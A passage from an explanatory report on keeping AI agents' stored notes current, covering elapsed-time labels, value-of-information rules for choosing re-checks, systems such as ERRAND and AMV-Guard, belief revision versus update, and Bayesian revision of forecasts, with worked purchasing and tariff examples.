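| Reorder from supplier A below 500 units | Last checked 50 days ago; review 19 days overdue |

This takes a short piece of code and no call to a model. The software has to recompute the lines each time the agent reads them, and the agent should never copy them into its notes, because "5 days ago" is correct for only one day. The software also has to refresh them during a long session. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked agents to work on some tasks for as long as 60 hours, and a line from the start of such a session would be more than two days out of date by the end.

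The rule fails when an entry has no usable date. If an entry says "after the consultation ends", software can't compute how much time has passed since then unless somebody has recorded when the consultation ended. It also can't determine from the calendar whether the agent answered the sales team or whether the tariff took effect. Even when the line is correct, the agent may still act unwisely, as the countdown in the negotiations showed.

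The rule is weakest when an agent has to judge whether a gap is long enough to matter, which is what TicToc tests. In an additional test, Cheng and colleagues gave the models the elapsed time itself, for example "2 minutes passed", so that they didn't have to subtract. Most models did no better than with plain timestamps, and the few that improved gained at most 1–4%. For the health check, the agent only needs to know that 6 May is before 5 June to see that the appointment is no longer ahead. To judge whether "last checked 53 days ago" is too old, it also needs to know how quickly delivery times change.

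If the entry has a change rate, software can also include in the line the chance that the fact has changed. At 1% a day, there is about a 41% chance that supplier A's delivery time has changed after 53 days without a check. The formula for a constant hazard would lower the tariff forecast to about 23%, but that figure is valid only if somebody has confirmed that the tariff isn't already in force, so the software should prompt for that check before showing it.

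## Choosing which entries to re-check

A check is worth making only if at least one possible answer would change what the agent does next. For example, on 20 April there is about a 41% chance that supplier A's delivery time has changed since the agent last checked it. But if the company has 2,000 units in stock and sells 40 a day, the stock will last 50 days, so the agent has no reason to order today whether deliveries take 12 days or 20.

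### The value of a check

Now suppose stock has fallen to 850 units, which will last 21 days. The agent can rely on the 12-day estimate and wait, or ignore it and order today. If it waits and deliveries have slowed to 20 days, the company will run out of stock, at a cost of 100. If it orders today and the estimate was right, the extra stock will tie up money and space, at a cost of 40.

Let $q$ be the chance that the entry is out of date. Relying on the entry has an expected cost of $100q$, and setting it aside has an expected cost of $40(1-q)$. Without a check, the agent should take whichever is smaller. A perfect check prevents both mistakes, so its value is the cost that the agent would otherwise have faced:

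$$\min\{100q,\ 40(1-q)\}$$

| Chance that the entry is out of date | Best choice without a check | Value of a perfect check |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Rely on it | 5 |
| 29% | Either | about 29 |
| 41% | Set it aside | about 24 |
| 95% | Set it aside | 2 |

Re-checking is most valuable when the agent is indifferent between its two options, which here means a 40/140, or about 29%, chance that the entry is out of date. It has little value when that chance is near 0% or 100%, because the agent already knows what to do. If the delivery time has a 1% chance of changing each day, the chance that it has changed since the evidence of 26 February reaches 29% after about 34 days, on 1 April, which happens to be the entry's review date.

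If the check costs 10, it is worth making when $q$ is between 10% and 75%. If the agent will face the same choice three times before the answer goes out of date, the check's value triples and the range widens to about 3–92%.

The formula counts only the benefit of learning whether the 12-day delivery time still holds, but an email to the supplier would also reveal the current delivery time. At 95% doubt, the agent should stop relying on the old figure without checking it, but it may still need to find out the current one.

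### Cheap checks at every use

Some checks take so little effort that the agent can make them every time it uses an entry. *When Nothing Announces the Change* (Ren and Zhang, 2026) describes an assistant that repays a friend for dinner. The user gives it a phone number, and the assistant looks up the matching payment account, sends the money and saves the account for next time. The number later passes to another contact. When the user makes the same request again, the assistant skips the lookup and pays a stranger.

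Ren and Zhang built 787 tasks in a simulated set of apps and had agents repeat each one six times. After the third run, they changed the underlying data without telling the agent. With an ordinary memory, the success rate fell from 83.4% to 18.4%. Their alternative saves each answer with the few facts it depends on, stored as queries and their results. Before the agent reuses an answer, software runs the queries again and compares the results, without calling a language model. With this memory, the success rate fell only from 80.7% to 70.6%. Agents that kept no memory and worked out every answer from scratch had a success rate of 68.9%, at a higher cost per success. After the change, the ordinary memory led to 143 irreversible actions on the wrong target, compared with one for the checked memory.

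In a test where the data changed several times at random, an extended version of the method also beat rules that give every entry a fixed lifetime. It scored 19 points higher and cost 40–48% less.

The approach requires a query that covers everything the answer depends on. When the answer is the top item in a large collection, Ren and Zhang's lighter checks look only at the few items that ranked highest before, so they can miss one that rises from further down. A purchasing agent could recheck a stock level or a listed price this way before every order, but it can't look up how long the next delivery will take. If finding out means sending an email and waiting a day, the agent has to choose which entries are worth an email.

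### How ERRAND spends a limited budget

In ERRAND, Wu and colleagues treat each check as an errand that takes actions away from the agent's main work. A scheduler uses only arithmetic to select which checks to run.

The scheduler starts with evidence from the agent's ordinary work. Whenever the agent encounters something that its notes describe, the scheduler compares what the agent sees with the recorded values. For a purchasing agent, every delivery would provide a check on the recorded delivery time, and every invoice a check on the recorded price and warehouse. This keeps frequently used entries current without extra checks, so the budget can go to the others.

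For those, the scheduler estimates what a check would be worth over the rest of the job:

$$V = \min\{q\ell,\ (1-q)g\} \times u \times \min\{\tau,\ T-t\} \times \xi$$

The first factor is the formula from the stock example, with $\ell$ for the loss from using a stale entry and $g$ for the loss from setting aside a good one. The agent uses the entry $u$ times per unit of time, and $T-t$ is the time left in the job. The last factor, $\xi$, is a discount for distance. $\tau$ is how long the answer will stay useful, measured as the time until doubt rises back to the level at which the agent would change its decision about using the entry. With $\ell = 100$ and $g = 40$, an answer about supplier A's delivery time would stay useful for about 34 days, and an answer about whether A is the cheapest for only about 18, because that fact changes faster.

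The scheduler then divides $V$ by the number of actions the check takes and compares the result with a threshold. The threshold rises while the agent is using up its allowance and falls while it has some to spare, but never below a fixed minimum. If no check meets the threshold, the agent carries on working.

Suppose the purchasing agent is considering three checks on 20 April, each for a single decision. The costs of a mistake are 100 and 40 for the first and third entries, and 20 either way for the second. The third entry concerns a backup supplier.

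| Entry | Doubt | Value of a check | Actions needed | Value per action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier A delivers within 12 days | 41% | 23.5 | 2 | 11.8 |
| Supplier A is the cheapest | 57% | 8.6 | 5 | 1.7 |
| Supplier B has the product in stock | 90% | 4.0 | 1 | 4.0 |

At a price of 5 per action, the agent should check only the delivery time. If it checked the most doubtful entry first, it would go to supplier B instead. The scheduler can also group checks with the same source. If the agent is already writing to supplier A about deliveries, asking for its current price takes very little extra work.

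The scheduler has three kinds of check and uses whichever adequate one takes the fewest resources. It can wait for ordinary work to show whether a fact still holds, look at something that tends to change along with the fact, or test the fact directly. To check a delivery time, it might wait for the next order to arrive, read recent customer reviews, or place a small test order.

When a check shows that a fact has changed, the scheduler replaces the old value but keeps it as an earlier version. If the fact later changes back, the agent can look up the old value instead of relearning it. The scheduler suspends entries that have become too doubtful to use, rather than deleting them, and keeps comparing them with what the agent happens to see. When Wu and colleagues stopped these comparisons, the success rate fell by 3.1 points.

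### How ERRAND performed

The main tests used Qwen3-8B, a small language model that learned nothing during the run. It received 26 correct entries about paths, objects and access rules in a simulated world, then spent 2,000 steps carrying out orders to go somewhere or fetch something. Stale entries cut its success rate from 85.8% to 6.3% on the steps that relied on them, so re-checking could have raised it a lot. The table gives the success rate on all steps where checking could matter, when at most 12 of every 100 actions could be checks.

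| Policy | Share of steps spent on checks | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 0% | 51.1% |
| Random entry | 10.6% | 60.8% |
| Fixed schedule | 10.8% | 61.4% |
| Most doubtful entry first | 12.1% | 61.9% |
| ERRAND | 10.9% | 71.9% |
| Perfect filter that hides stale entries | 0% | 53.8% |

Wu and colleagues call the policy of checking the most doubtful entries first "eager revalidation". It did barely better than picking entries at random, while ERRAND beat it by 10 points. With no limit on checks, the eager policy used 70.7% of its steps on them but reached only 67.4%. ERRAND stopped checking on its own after using 11.0% of its steps. The perfect filter hid exactly the stale entries, but this helped little because the agent then had nothing to replace them with.

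ERRAND's 10-point lead fell to 1.8 points when counting only the steps where the agent used an entry, and a lead that small could be due to chance. On those steps, the lead was clearer, at about 5 points, in a version of the world where more of the work took place away from the busiest sites. The order of checks matters only when the budget is tight. In a separate simulation with plenty of budget, ERRAND's ordering gained nothing.

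The half-life rule did much worse when facts changed faster. In a second simulated world, made up of software tools, Wu and colleagues set the rule's checking schedule from published half-lives and then varied how fast facts really changed. At the slowest pace, the half-life rule succeeded on 68.3% of steps and ERRAND on 69.7%. At ten times that pace, the half-life rule succeeded on only 46.7%, compared with 67.5% for ERRAND and 62.5% for checking the most doubtful entry first. The half-life rule kept its original rates throughout, so this is a good argument against using published rates and never correcting them. A schedule that the agent re-estimated from its own checks might do much better.

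Wu and colleagues illustrate the method with an entry about the type of fuse a certain object needs. The fuse type changed at step 641. The eager agent had checked the entry at step 503, when it was still right, and failed a delivery at step 720. ERRAND held off because, by its estimate, a check wasn't yet worthwhile. At step 690 it ran an errand to the same place for a different entry, saw the new fuse type and completed the matching delivery at step 722. The example shows how an agent can use evidence it comes across while checking something else, but ERRAND was also partly lucky. Its deadline for settling the doubt was step 742, so without the other errand it could well have failed too.

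These tests used scripted worlds where facts switch between two states and the scheduler knows how many actions a check will take. With a 4-billion-parameter model, the advantage over eager checking shrank to 2.1 points, and Wu and colleagues tried no model larger than 8 billion parameters. They also gave the agent its entries instead of having it write them. An agent that writes its own notes mostly records things along its usual route, where it can keep correcting them from what it sees without taking extra actions. A purchasing agent that wrote its own four entries would therefore probably gain less from spending actions on checks than the agent in these tests did.

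### Past changes and future opportunities

A simpler way to choose is to re-check the entries that have changed most often. Bharti tested this on the directory of agent tools. Among entries the auditor has seen before, re-checking the 5% that have changed most often catches only about 20% of those whose descriptions later change, which is about four times as many as a random 5% would catch. A few entries that change often can account for most of the changes but only a small share of the entries that need re-checking.

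New entries have no past changes to rank them by. About half of the description changes in Bharti's test period were in entries too new to be ranked, so the auditor would catch only about 10% of all the entries whose descriptions changed. Anyone who uses past changes to decide which entries to re-check should reserve some checks for new ones.

An agent may also do better to save a check for later. *When Should Agents Check External State?* (Di, Shi and colleagues, 2026) studies instructions that an agent should carry out only after something happens, such as releasing an order once the supplier's website shows that it has passed inspection. The agent can check the website only a limited number of times. If it checks at fixed intervals, it may notice the change late. Concentrating checks around the expected date wastes them if the inspection is delayed, and waiting longer after each unchanged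 result can leave a long gap just before the change.

Di and colleagues recorded complete week-long simulations, then worked out which schedule of checks would have given the best result within the query budget. They trained a simple statistical model to imitate those schedules using only what the agent would have known before each check, including the remaining budget. In one benchmark, checking everything relevant took about 209 queries on average, and the tightest budget allowed 10. When checks were very scarce, the trained model scored 1.92–2.58 points higher than the best hand-written schedule on a 100-point scale that penalises both missed and mistaken actions. It could also match that schedule's results with 16–33% fewer checks.

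These gains are modest and depend on checks being scarce. When the budget was large enough to cover the useful checks, it was enough to judge whether each one would improve the current decision. That simpler policy used 42–54% fewer checks than an unlimited one and lost almost no quality. For the tariff forecast, saving checks for later makes sense only if the agent has very few and has some reason to expect news at a particular time, such as the end of the consultation.

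### Letting the action decide

An entry can be reliable enough for one action but not for another. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a shipping address that an agent stored 60 days ago with 72% confidence. If the agent is about to send printed documents, checking the address is more trouble than a mistake would be. If it is about to send something valuable, it should confirm the address first, and decline to ship if it can't. The entry is the same in both cases, so the agent can't tell them apart using a score based on the entry alone.

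AMV-Guard is a system that sits between an agent's plan and its actions. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a shipping address is wrong, and a check that is right 90% of the time. Running the check counts as a loss of 1, and declining to ship counts as a loss of 5. In 100 such cases, the check would confirm the address in 82, including one where the address is wrong. It would contradict the address in the other 18, and the address would be wrong in nine of those.

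A check helps only if the agent declines to ship after a bad result. If it ships regardless, it still sends ten parcels in a hundred to the wrong address, and it has also spent resources on the checks. Wang and colleagues point out that a planner will therefore never make a check if it scores checks by how much they reduce the expected loss from a fixed action.

If the agent follows the check's result, it pays 1 for the check, declines in 18% of cases at an average cost of 0.9, and ships to a wrong address in 1% of cases. With $\theta$ for the cost of a wrong shipment, the three options compare as follows:

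| Cost of a wrong shipment | Ship without checking ($0.1\theta$) | Check first ($1.9 + 0.01\theta$) | Decline | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1.5 | 2.05 | 5 | Ship |
| 100 | 10 | 2.9 | 5 | Check |
| 400 | 40 | 5.9 | 5 | Decline |

The agent should ship without checking if a mistake would cost less than about 21, check first if it would cost between about 21 and 310, and decline above that. Higher stakes don't always justify a check, because above 310 the one wrong address in a hundred that the check misses is too expensive. A perfect check that cost less than 4.5 would be worth making however high the stakes.

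The upper limit also assumes that the agent can check only once. Suppose a second check is available at the same cost and its errors are independent of the first check's. At a cost of 400, the agent could check once, decline if the result is bad, and otherwise check again. The expected cost is about 3.6, which is less than the 5 for declining, even though a single check isn't worth making. For this reason, AMV-Guard looks two checks ahead when no single check seems worthwhile. In one comparison, this feature raised the share of safe actions that the system allowed from 17% to 100%.

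The full system uses a language model and the rules of the tools involved to identify which stored facts an action relies on. It uses each fact's age, source and any conflicting evidence to estimate how likely the fact is to be wrong. It then chooses checks one at a time, using the result of each to choose the next. When Wang and colleagues replaced the estimates with the raw confidence figures, the system made no checks and let through harmful actions in 65.8% of cases.

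### How AMV-Guard performed

Wang and colleagues tested AMV-Guard on 640 simulated phone tasks, such as sending messages and changing settings, and repeated the test three times. They compared it with a version that had the same information but chose its checks in advance. AMV-Guard reduced the average effort spent on checking by 34%, from 1.84 to 1.22, and neither version approved a harmful action. A policy of checking everything possible raised the average effort to 1.98 and still led to harm in 23.7% of cases, because it accepted good results without accounting for how reliable the checks were.

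AMV-Guard let an action go ahead in 44.2% of cases, compared with 38.8% for the version with fixed checks. Both figures are low largely because Wang and colleagues altered so many facts in the test that two thirds of the proposed actions would have done harm. AMV-Guard allowed every safe action, and some of the others after the agent had revised its plan. In another 32% of cases the agent finished without needing an approved action, and in the remaining cases, about a quarter, neither happened.

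In a separate test, Wang and colleagues kept the entry and the action the same and changed only how serious a mistake would be. The system checked the entry in none of the low-stakes cases, 15.8% of the medium-stakes cases and 62.8% of the high-stakes cases. It let no harmful actions through when the stakes were high, but when they were medium it let them through in 64.2% of cases, the same rate as a version that ignored the stakes. Whoever sets the stakes therefore decides how much harm the system lets through.

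The results were weaker in a different set of simulated apps, where Wang and colleagues used only the part of the system that decides when to check. It cut the cost of checking by 21% compared with fixed checks, but harmful actions still got through in 7.9% of cases, and the agent finished fewer tasks (28.0% against 30.5%). With only 100 tasks, these differences are uncertain. Both tests also give the system the reliability of each check, and they count only the kinds of harm the simulator can score. A purchasing agent would have to estimate how often a supplier keeps a promise of "12 days", and someone would have to decide how much harm disappointing a customer does.

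### What agents check when left to themselves

In TicToc, models were poor at judging whether a single old result was still good enough to use. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (Nakayashiki, 2026) studied how models choose which of several old notes to check when they can't check them all.

In the main experiment, an agent takes over marketing at a software company and inherits six one-line notes. According to one note, a discount brought in 31% more new accounts but hurt renewals, and should not be used again. On day 76 the agent can look up the original records behind two of the six notes. On day 79 a competitor cuts its prices for a second time, and the agent has to respond without looking up any more records. In half of the runs, a record from day 68 had withdrawn the warning and approved discounts as a response to price competition, but the note still contained the old advice. An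 agent that looked up the note's source would see both the original record and the one from day 68.

Six models from Anthropic and OpenAI looked up the record behind the warning in 20.1% of runs, compared with the 33% expected from picking two notes at random. When Nakayashiki removed only the warning from the note, the models looked up the record in 66.9% of runs, so a firm statement seems to have discouraged them from checking.

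Where the warning had been withdrawn, the agents followed the outdated version in 116 of 150 runs, or 77.3%. All 32 agents that looked up the record acted on the current version, compared with 2 of the 118 that didn't. The models differed widely. Claude Opus 5 never looked up the record in these runs, while Claude Sonnet 5 failed to do so in only 24% of them.

Nakayashiki then replaced one of the two records each agent chose to check with the record behind the warning. Without adding any checks, this raised the number of decisions that matched the current record from 34 to 145 out of 150, a gain of 74 percentage points. When the record confirmed the warning, the replacement made almost no difference. In a similar test on ten other models, the gain was 62 percentage points.

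A purchasing version of the experiment gave a similar result. In this version, the note was a warning against relying on a low-cost supplier that had missed its delivery targets, but a later review showed that 96–97% of its deliveries arrived on time. Agents followed the outdated warning in 74.7% of runs, and redirecting one check improved their decisions by 61 points. The scenario had mistakenly given the agent three days to make a supplier change that would take six weeks. After Nakayashiki corrected the deadline, the gain was 73 points.

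A larger budget also helped, though it had to cover most of the notes:

| Checks allowed for six notes | Found by random choice | Found by the agents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 5.3% |
| 2 | 33% | 17.0% |
| 3 | 50% | 41.7% |
| 4 | 67% | 88.7% |

It worked better to add one sentence telling the agent to prefer notes that "state a limit or prohibition on one of the candidate directions", without revealing which note was out of date. Nakayashiki tested this on a set of notes, three of which contained warnings. With two checks, the agents found the outdated note in 99.7% of runs, compared with 10.0% without the sentence. All 150 decisions matched the current record, compared with 16 of the 150 without it. Telling the agents to prefer the oldest notes had no effect. Showing the date of the latest record beside every note didn't clearly help either, perhaps because a new date shows that something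 was added but not whether it contradicts the note.

The sentence did more to get agents to check warnings than to help them choose which one to check. With one check, they found the outdated warning in 43.7% of runs, not far above the 33% expected from picking one of the three at random, and two of the six models did worse than chance.

The agents' choices may also have been more reasonable than the results suggest. None of the agents whose warning against discounts had been withdrawn was planning to offer one when it chose its checks on day 76. The warning couldn't change their immediate decisions, so by the usual rule it wasn't worth checking. But a competitor had already started undercutting the company, and an agent that looked a few days ahead could have seen that a discount might soon be attractive. Nakayashiki doesn't claim that the agents chose badly on average, since the experiment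 doesn't show how often such warnings go out of date in practice.

Nakayashiki wrote both scenarios, and each has only six notes. In both, the outdated note forbids the action that has become attractive, which suits a rule about prohibitions. The mistake is also fairly mild, since an agent that obeys an old warning misses an opportunity. An outdated permission, such as "supplier A is approved for urgent orders", could do more damage, and a rule that favours prohibitions would direct checks away from it. A purchasing agent might do better if told to check whatever allows or forbids the order it is about to place, but Nakayashiki didn't test that wording.

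## Revising an entry when new evidence contradicts it

Suppose supplier A writes on 25 March that customers should allow 20 days for delivery, without saying since when. The agent's notes still list 12 days. The agent should clearly plan its next order around 20 days. It is harder to decide what to do with the old entry, the other facts it took from the same email, and an order from 6 March that hasn't arrived yet, because that depends on whether 12 days was ever true.

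### The standard theory of changing beliefs

Philosophers and computer scientists have studied such questions as a subject of their own, belief revision, since the mid-1980s. The dominant theory is the AGM model, which takes its name from Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) explains, the model treats an agent's beliefs as a set of sentences that includes everything that follows logically from them. To *revise* the set, the agent adds a new sentence and removes whatever it must to stay consistent. A revision has to meet six basic postulates:

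- **Closure:** The new set again includes everything that follows from it.
- **Success:** The new set includes the new information.
- **Inclusion:** The new set includes nothing beyond what the old beliefs and the new information jointly imply.
- **Vacuity:** If the new information doesn't contradict the old beliefs, the agent keeps all of them.
- **Consistency:** The new set contains no contradiction, unless the new information contradicts itself.
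- **Extensionality:** Two wordings of the same information lead to the same result.

Two further postulates cover pieces of information that arrive together. If supplier A announces slower deliveries and a higher price in one message, the agent should end up with the same beliefs as if it had revised its beliefs to reflect the slower deliveries and then simply added the higher price, as long as the price doesn't contradict what it believes after the revision.

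The guiding idea is to change as little as possible, but the postulates don't determine which belief to give up. For example, an agent may believe that supplier A ships from its nearest warehouse and that orders from there take 12 days. A delivery time of 20 days contradicts the combination, and dropping either belief would restore consistency. Gärdenfors proposed ranking beliefs by *entrenchment*, meaning how useful they are for inquiry and explanation, and giving up the least entrenched first. An agent could use the strength of the evidence behind each entry as a rough substitute.

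Success is the most controversial of the six postulates because it requires the agent to believe any new information it receives. That would be dangerous for an agent that reads emails from strangers. Later models let an agent reject some new information.

The Recovery postulate, which concerns removing beliefs, has also drawn objections. It requires that if an agent gives up a belief and later accepts it again, the agent also regains every other belief it lost in giving up the first. In the encyclopedia's example, a reader learns from a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then hears that the book is a historical novel and stops believing that she had any children. When a reliable source later confirms that she had a child, the reader shouldn't go back to believing that she had both a son and a daughter. An undo function in a memory store would make this mistake. If the agent withdraws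 several entries because their source was bad, it should record that reason so that later evidence for one of them doesn't restore the rest.

### Was the entry wrong, or did the world change?

The AGM model doesn't explicitly represent time. In *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it* (1992), Hirofumi Katsuno and Alberto Mendelzon argue that its postulates suit only *revision*, in which an agent learns something new about a world that hasn't changed. They call it *update* when the agent brings its beliefs up to date after the world changes, and this needs different rules.

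*Relevance in Belief Update* (Aravanis, 2021) retells their main example. Somebody looks into a dim room and sees that either a book or a magazine is on the table, but not both. A robot is then told to put the book on the floor if it is on the table. Afterwards, the book is certainly not on the table. This doesn't contradict anything the observer believed, so by Vacuity they should still believe that one of the two objects is on the table, which must be the magazine. But if the magazine was already on the floor, moving the book can't have put it on the table.

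Katsuno and Mendelzon's update treats each possible starting situation separately. If the book was on the table, the table is now empty; if the magazine was, it is still there. The observer can't tell which, so they should believe only that the book is not on the table. The AGM answer would be right if nobody had touched anything and someone with better eyesight had reported that the object wasn't the book.

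The purchasing agent faces the same choice with supplier A's message. The 12-day figure may have been wrong from the start, because the supplier had counted from dispatch rather than from the order, or it may have been right until the warehouse closed on 20 March.

| | 12 days was never right (revision) | 12 days was right, then changed (update) |
|---|---|---|
| Order of 6 March | Due on 26 March, so wait | Due on 18 March, so ask why it is a week late |
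| Old entry | Mark it as an error and date the 20 days from 26 February | Give it an end date and keep it as history |
| Other facts from the same email | Re-check the important ones | Leave them as they are |
| Change rate | There is no change to count | Count one change |

Which explanation is right also affects how much the agent should trust supplier A. Suppose nine of the supplier's ten earlier statements proved correct. If it was mistaken about delivery, its record falls to nine out of eleven, or 82%. If the statement was true at the time, the record rises to ten out of eleven, or 91%. Before blaming the supplier, the agent should check its entry against the email text it saved, because it may have copied the number wrongly.

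Often the agent doesn't know which explanation is right. Boutilier (1995), in *Generalized Update*, argues that routine changes of belief involve both revision and update. In one example, a warehouse agent believes from yesterday's forecast that it is snowing on Route 1, so it expects several trucks to be late. When one arrives on time, the agent has to record the arrival, but it should also conclude that it probably didn't snow and stop expecting the other trucks to be late. Katsuno and Mendelzon's rules offer no natural way to reach that conclusion. Boutilier's method ranks complete explanations by the plausibility of the starting situation, the event, and the event's outcome. The agent then believes whatever follows from the most plausible explanations.

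The missing order is evidence of this kind. Suppose the agent at first thinks a change is four times as likely as a mistake. If 12 days was right on 6 March, an order would still be missing 19 days later perhaps 2% of the time. If deliveries have always taken 20 days, this would happen perhaps 60% of the time. The odds of a mistake against a change go from 1:4 to 60:8, which makes a mistake about 88% likely. The agent should therefore give the order a few more days and recheck what else it took from the February email. It should also send supplier A a message asking when the 20 days began, since the answer would settle the question.

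### How far a forecast should move

That calculation used Bayes' theorem in its odds form. For a hypothesis $H$ and a piece of evidence $E$:

$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\text{not } H \mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \text{not } H)}$$

The last fraction is the *likelihood ratio*, which measures how much more often the evidence appears when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. A ratio of 1 means the evidence is irrelevant, however dramatic it seems.

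On 20 April, with no tariff in force, the tariff forecast is about 23%, or odds of 0.29 to 1. The table shows how much each piece of news should change it. The chances in the middle columns are invented, and in practice the agent has to estimate them.

| News on 20 April | Chance of seeing it if the tariff is coming | Chance if it isn't | Likelihood ratio | New forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The minister repeats that she favours the tariff | 90% | 80% | 1.1 | 25% |
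| A newspaper reports that officials are drafting an order | 60% | 30% | 2 | 37% |
| The government publishes a draft order | 90% | 5% | 18 | 84% |
| The government extends the consultation into the summer | 5% | 50% | 0.1 | 3% |

The revised forecast depends as much on the starting probability as on the evidence. An agent that never lowered its original forecast of 40% would end up at 57% instead of 37% after the newspaper report, even though it judged the report correctly.

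An agent *over-reacts* if it moves the odds further than the likelihood ratio justifies, and *under-reacts* if it moves them less. If it went to 60% after the newspaper report, it would be treating a likelihood ratio of 2 as 5. If it went only to 50% after the draft order, it would be treating a ratio of 18 as 3.4. The best human forecasters in tournaments mostly revised in small steps, but a published draft order justifies a large one.

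An agent can easily over-react by counting the same evidence twice. If a second newspaper repeats the first one's report, it adds almost no new evidence, but an agent that doubled the odds again would arrive at 54%. Each forecast therefore needs a list of the evidence it already includes.

An agent's past forecasts can show whether it over-reacts or under-reacts to news, even when nobody knows the right likelihood ratios. If its forecasts tend to jump and then fall back, it over-reacts. If a first move tends to continue in the same direction over the following days, it under-reacts, because it could have made the whole move at once. A forecast that something will happen by a deadline should drift down on most days, when nothing happens, and occasionally jump, so the test has to include the jumps or the drift will look like under-reaction.

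### How one AI forecaster revised its forecasts

*Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (Chai, Liao and colleagues, 2026) documents such changes. Its system, DeepForecaster, is a 35-billion-parameter model that researches a question on the web. When it finishes a line of research, it writes down its current probabilities, the evidence, what it has searched for and what remains to be done. The software then clears everything else from its context. New probabilities replace the old ones, but new evidence is added to what was already recorded.

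Chai and colleagues trained two versions, one with PPO and one with GRPO, both reinforcement learning methods, and compared the first and last probabilities each version wrote down. The table gives average Brier scores, where lower is better.

| Questions | PPO version, first to last | GRPO version, first to last |
|---|---|---|
| 229 from ForecastBench | 0.200 to 0.160 | 0.176 to 0.183 |
| 53 from FutureX | 0.153 to 0.133 | 0.121 to 0.116 |
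| 126 from the prediction market Polymarket | 0.177 to 0.147 | 0.187 to 0.153 |

Forecasts improved in five of the six comparisons. For the PPO version, most of the improvement came early, and scores changed little over the last quarter of the recorded updates.

Both versions also became more confident on all three sets, but the increase in confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. On ForecastBench, the GRPO version's average confidence in the side it favoured rose from 69.8% to 74.9%, while its score got slightly worse. On the Polymarket questions, scores improved by about 0.03 although confidence rose by only 1.6 percentage points. An agent therefore shouldn't treat growing certainty as a sign that its research is working or as a reason to stop checking.

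One question was whether Airbnb's share price would reach $188 during the week of 31 August. The PPO version found a daily high of $189.33 and put the probability at 98%. It then noticed that only prices after the market's creation counted, so the high might not qualify. Its forecast fell to 58%, then 47% and finally 45%, and the share price didn't reach the target. In Katsuno and Mendelzon's terms this was a revision, because the agent had misunderstood the evidence and the world hadn't changed.

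In another case, the GRPO version gave a 4% chance that a character would say "leprechaun" in an episode of a television series, because the word is rare. When new evidence showed that a central character is half leprechaun, it raised the forecast to 94%, and the character did say the word. The revision multiplied the odds by more than 300, which would be far too much for most evidence. A large correction made sense here because the first forecast didn't account for what the series was about.

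In both cases, the agent also saw the market's price before settling on a forecast, so some of the improvement may come from copying other people. Each record covers a single research session, and most of the evidence that was new to the agent already existed when the session began. The records show that further research usually helps, but not how well an agent would revise a forecast over three months.

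The training method is relevant to over-reaction because another language model graded each stretch of research partly on whether the agent changed its probabilities in proportion to new evidence. The grading model did not know the outcome, and an agent could earn full marks for keeping its forecast if it had found no good reason to change it. Chai and colleagues avoided grading by outcome partly because, in 150 research sessions by other agents, sessions with reasoning errors led to the right prediction about as often as sessions without them.

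### When the old and new versions are both in view

An agent can receive a correction, store it and still act on the old value. Both small models did this in the experiment by Poikarayil and colleagues. The presence of an outdated statement caused 50 wrong answers, and all 50 gave the outdated value.

Poikarayil and colleagues found that retrieving more text made the weaker model, Qwen2.5-7B, less accurate. The model answered 100 questions using the statements that a keyword search ranked highest. It got 45% right with about four statements per question but 32% with about 34, even though these always included the newest version of the fact. On a longer list of facts, accuracy fell from 69% to 58%.

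The models may have used the outdated values because these often matched their training data, rather than because old versions are misleading in themselves. A test with unfamiliar names could separate the two causes. A supplier's delivery time isn't common knowledge, so the effect on a purchasing agent may be smaller.

Stronger models seem to handle changed facts better when they can see the full conversation. In a June 2026 experiment, GPT-5.4 correctly answered 92% of LongMemEval's questions about changed facts with the full conversation, but only 77% when it had to rely on a limited-size memory that it maintained itself. The model could usually identify the current value, so most of the loss came from how it kept its notes. In a smaller test, accuracy with such a memory fell from 68% to 28% as the conversation grew 24 times longer, and increasing the memory limit in proportion didn't help.

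The same researchers built a training environment that rewards an agent for answering with the current value and penalises outdated answers. Training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model in it raised accuracy on unseen conversations from 9.0% to 16.7%. The model still got five out of six questions wrong, and the result comes from a single run.

*Agent Memory as Rate-Limited Filtering* (2026) reports a similar gap between reading changes and keeping track of them. One model interpreted 35,743 of 35,744 event lines correctly when it saw them one at a time, but scored below 0.6 out of 1 when it had to apply the same changes to a table itself. Having ordinary code maintain the table closed about half of the remaining gap for one of the models that answered questions from the stored notes.

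### Choosing the current version in code

If code is more reliable at keeping a table, it might also be more reliable at choosing the newest version of a fact. Reddy and Challaram (2026) tested this in *Reliable Post-Retrieval Assembly for Agent Memory*, using MemoryAgentBench, the same set of numbered statements that Poikarayil and colleagues used. A search found ten relevant statements, and GPT-4o mini then either answered directly or first listed every statement that matched the question. When it listed them, either the model or a line of code picked the one with the highest number.

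| Method | Accuracy, average of four lists | Accuracy, longest list |
|---|---|---|
| Model answers directly | 67.2% | 61% |
| Model lists the candidates and picks the newest | 76.0% | 82% |
| Model lists the candidates and code picks the newest | 78.0% | 82% |

Most of the gain came from listing the candidates before choosing. The code added only two points on average and nothing on the longest list, so the model could usually compare the numbers once it had a clean list. The direct method also used a different prompt and more random sampling, so the table doesn't show how much the list alone contributed. Code is still useful because the agent's developer can test the rule and see why it chose a version.

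Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Bookkeeping, Composition, or Unreachable Gold?*, ran the newest-wins rule on this benchmark without a language model. Their program matched statements to 35 sentence patterns and kept the last value for each fact. It correctly answered 80.25% of all 800 questions and 94% of those that need only one fact. In 67 of the cases it got wrong, the benchmark's official answer depended on a statement that a later one had replaced. For example, the list first gives New Delhi as India's capital and later gives Grosseto, but the official answer is still New Delhi. An agent that followed the instructions perfectly would lose those points. Most of these cases are questions that combine several facts, so low scores on such questions are partly due to the benchmark itself.

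Reddy and Challaram found no benefit from their method on 45 LongMemEval questions about changed facts. It answered 26 correctly, compared with 29 for the direct method, a difference that could easily be chance. One question it got wrong was about the state before the current one, where picking the newest version guarantees a wrong answer.

### Hiding or marking what is out of date

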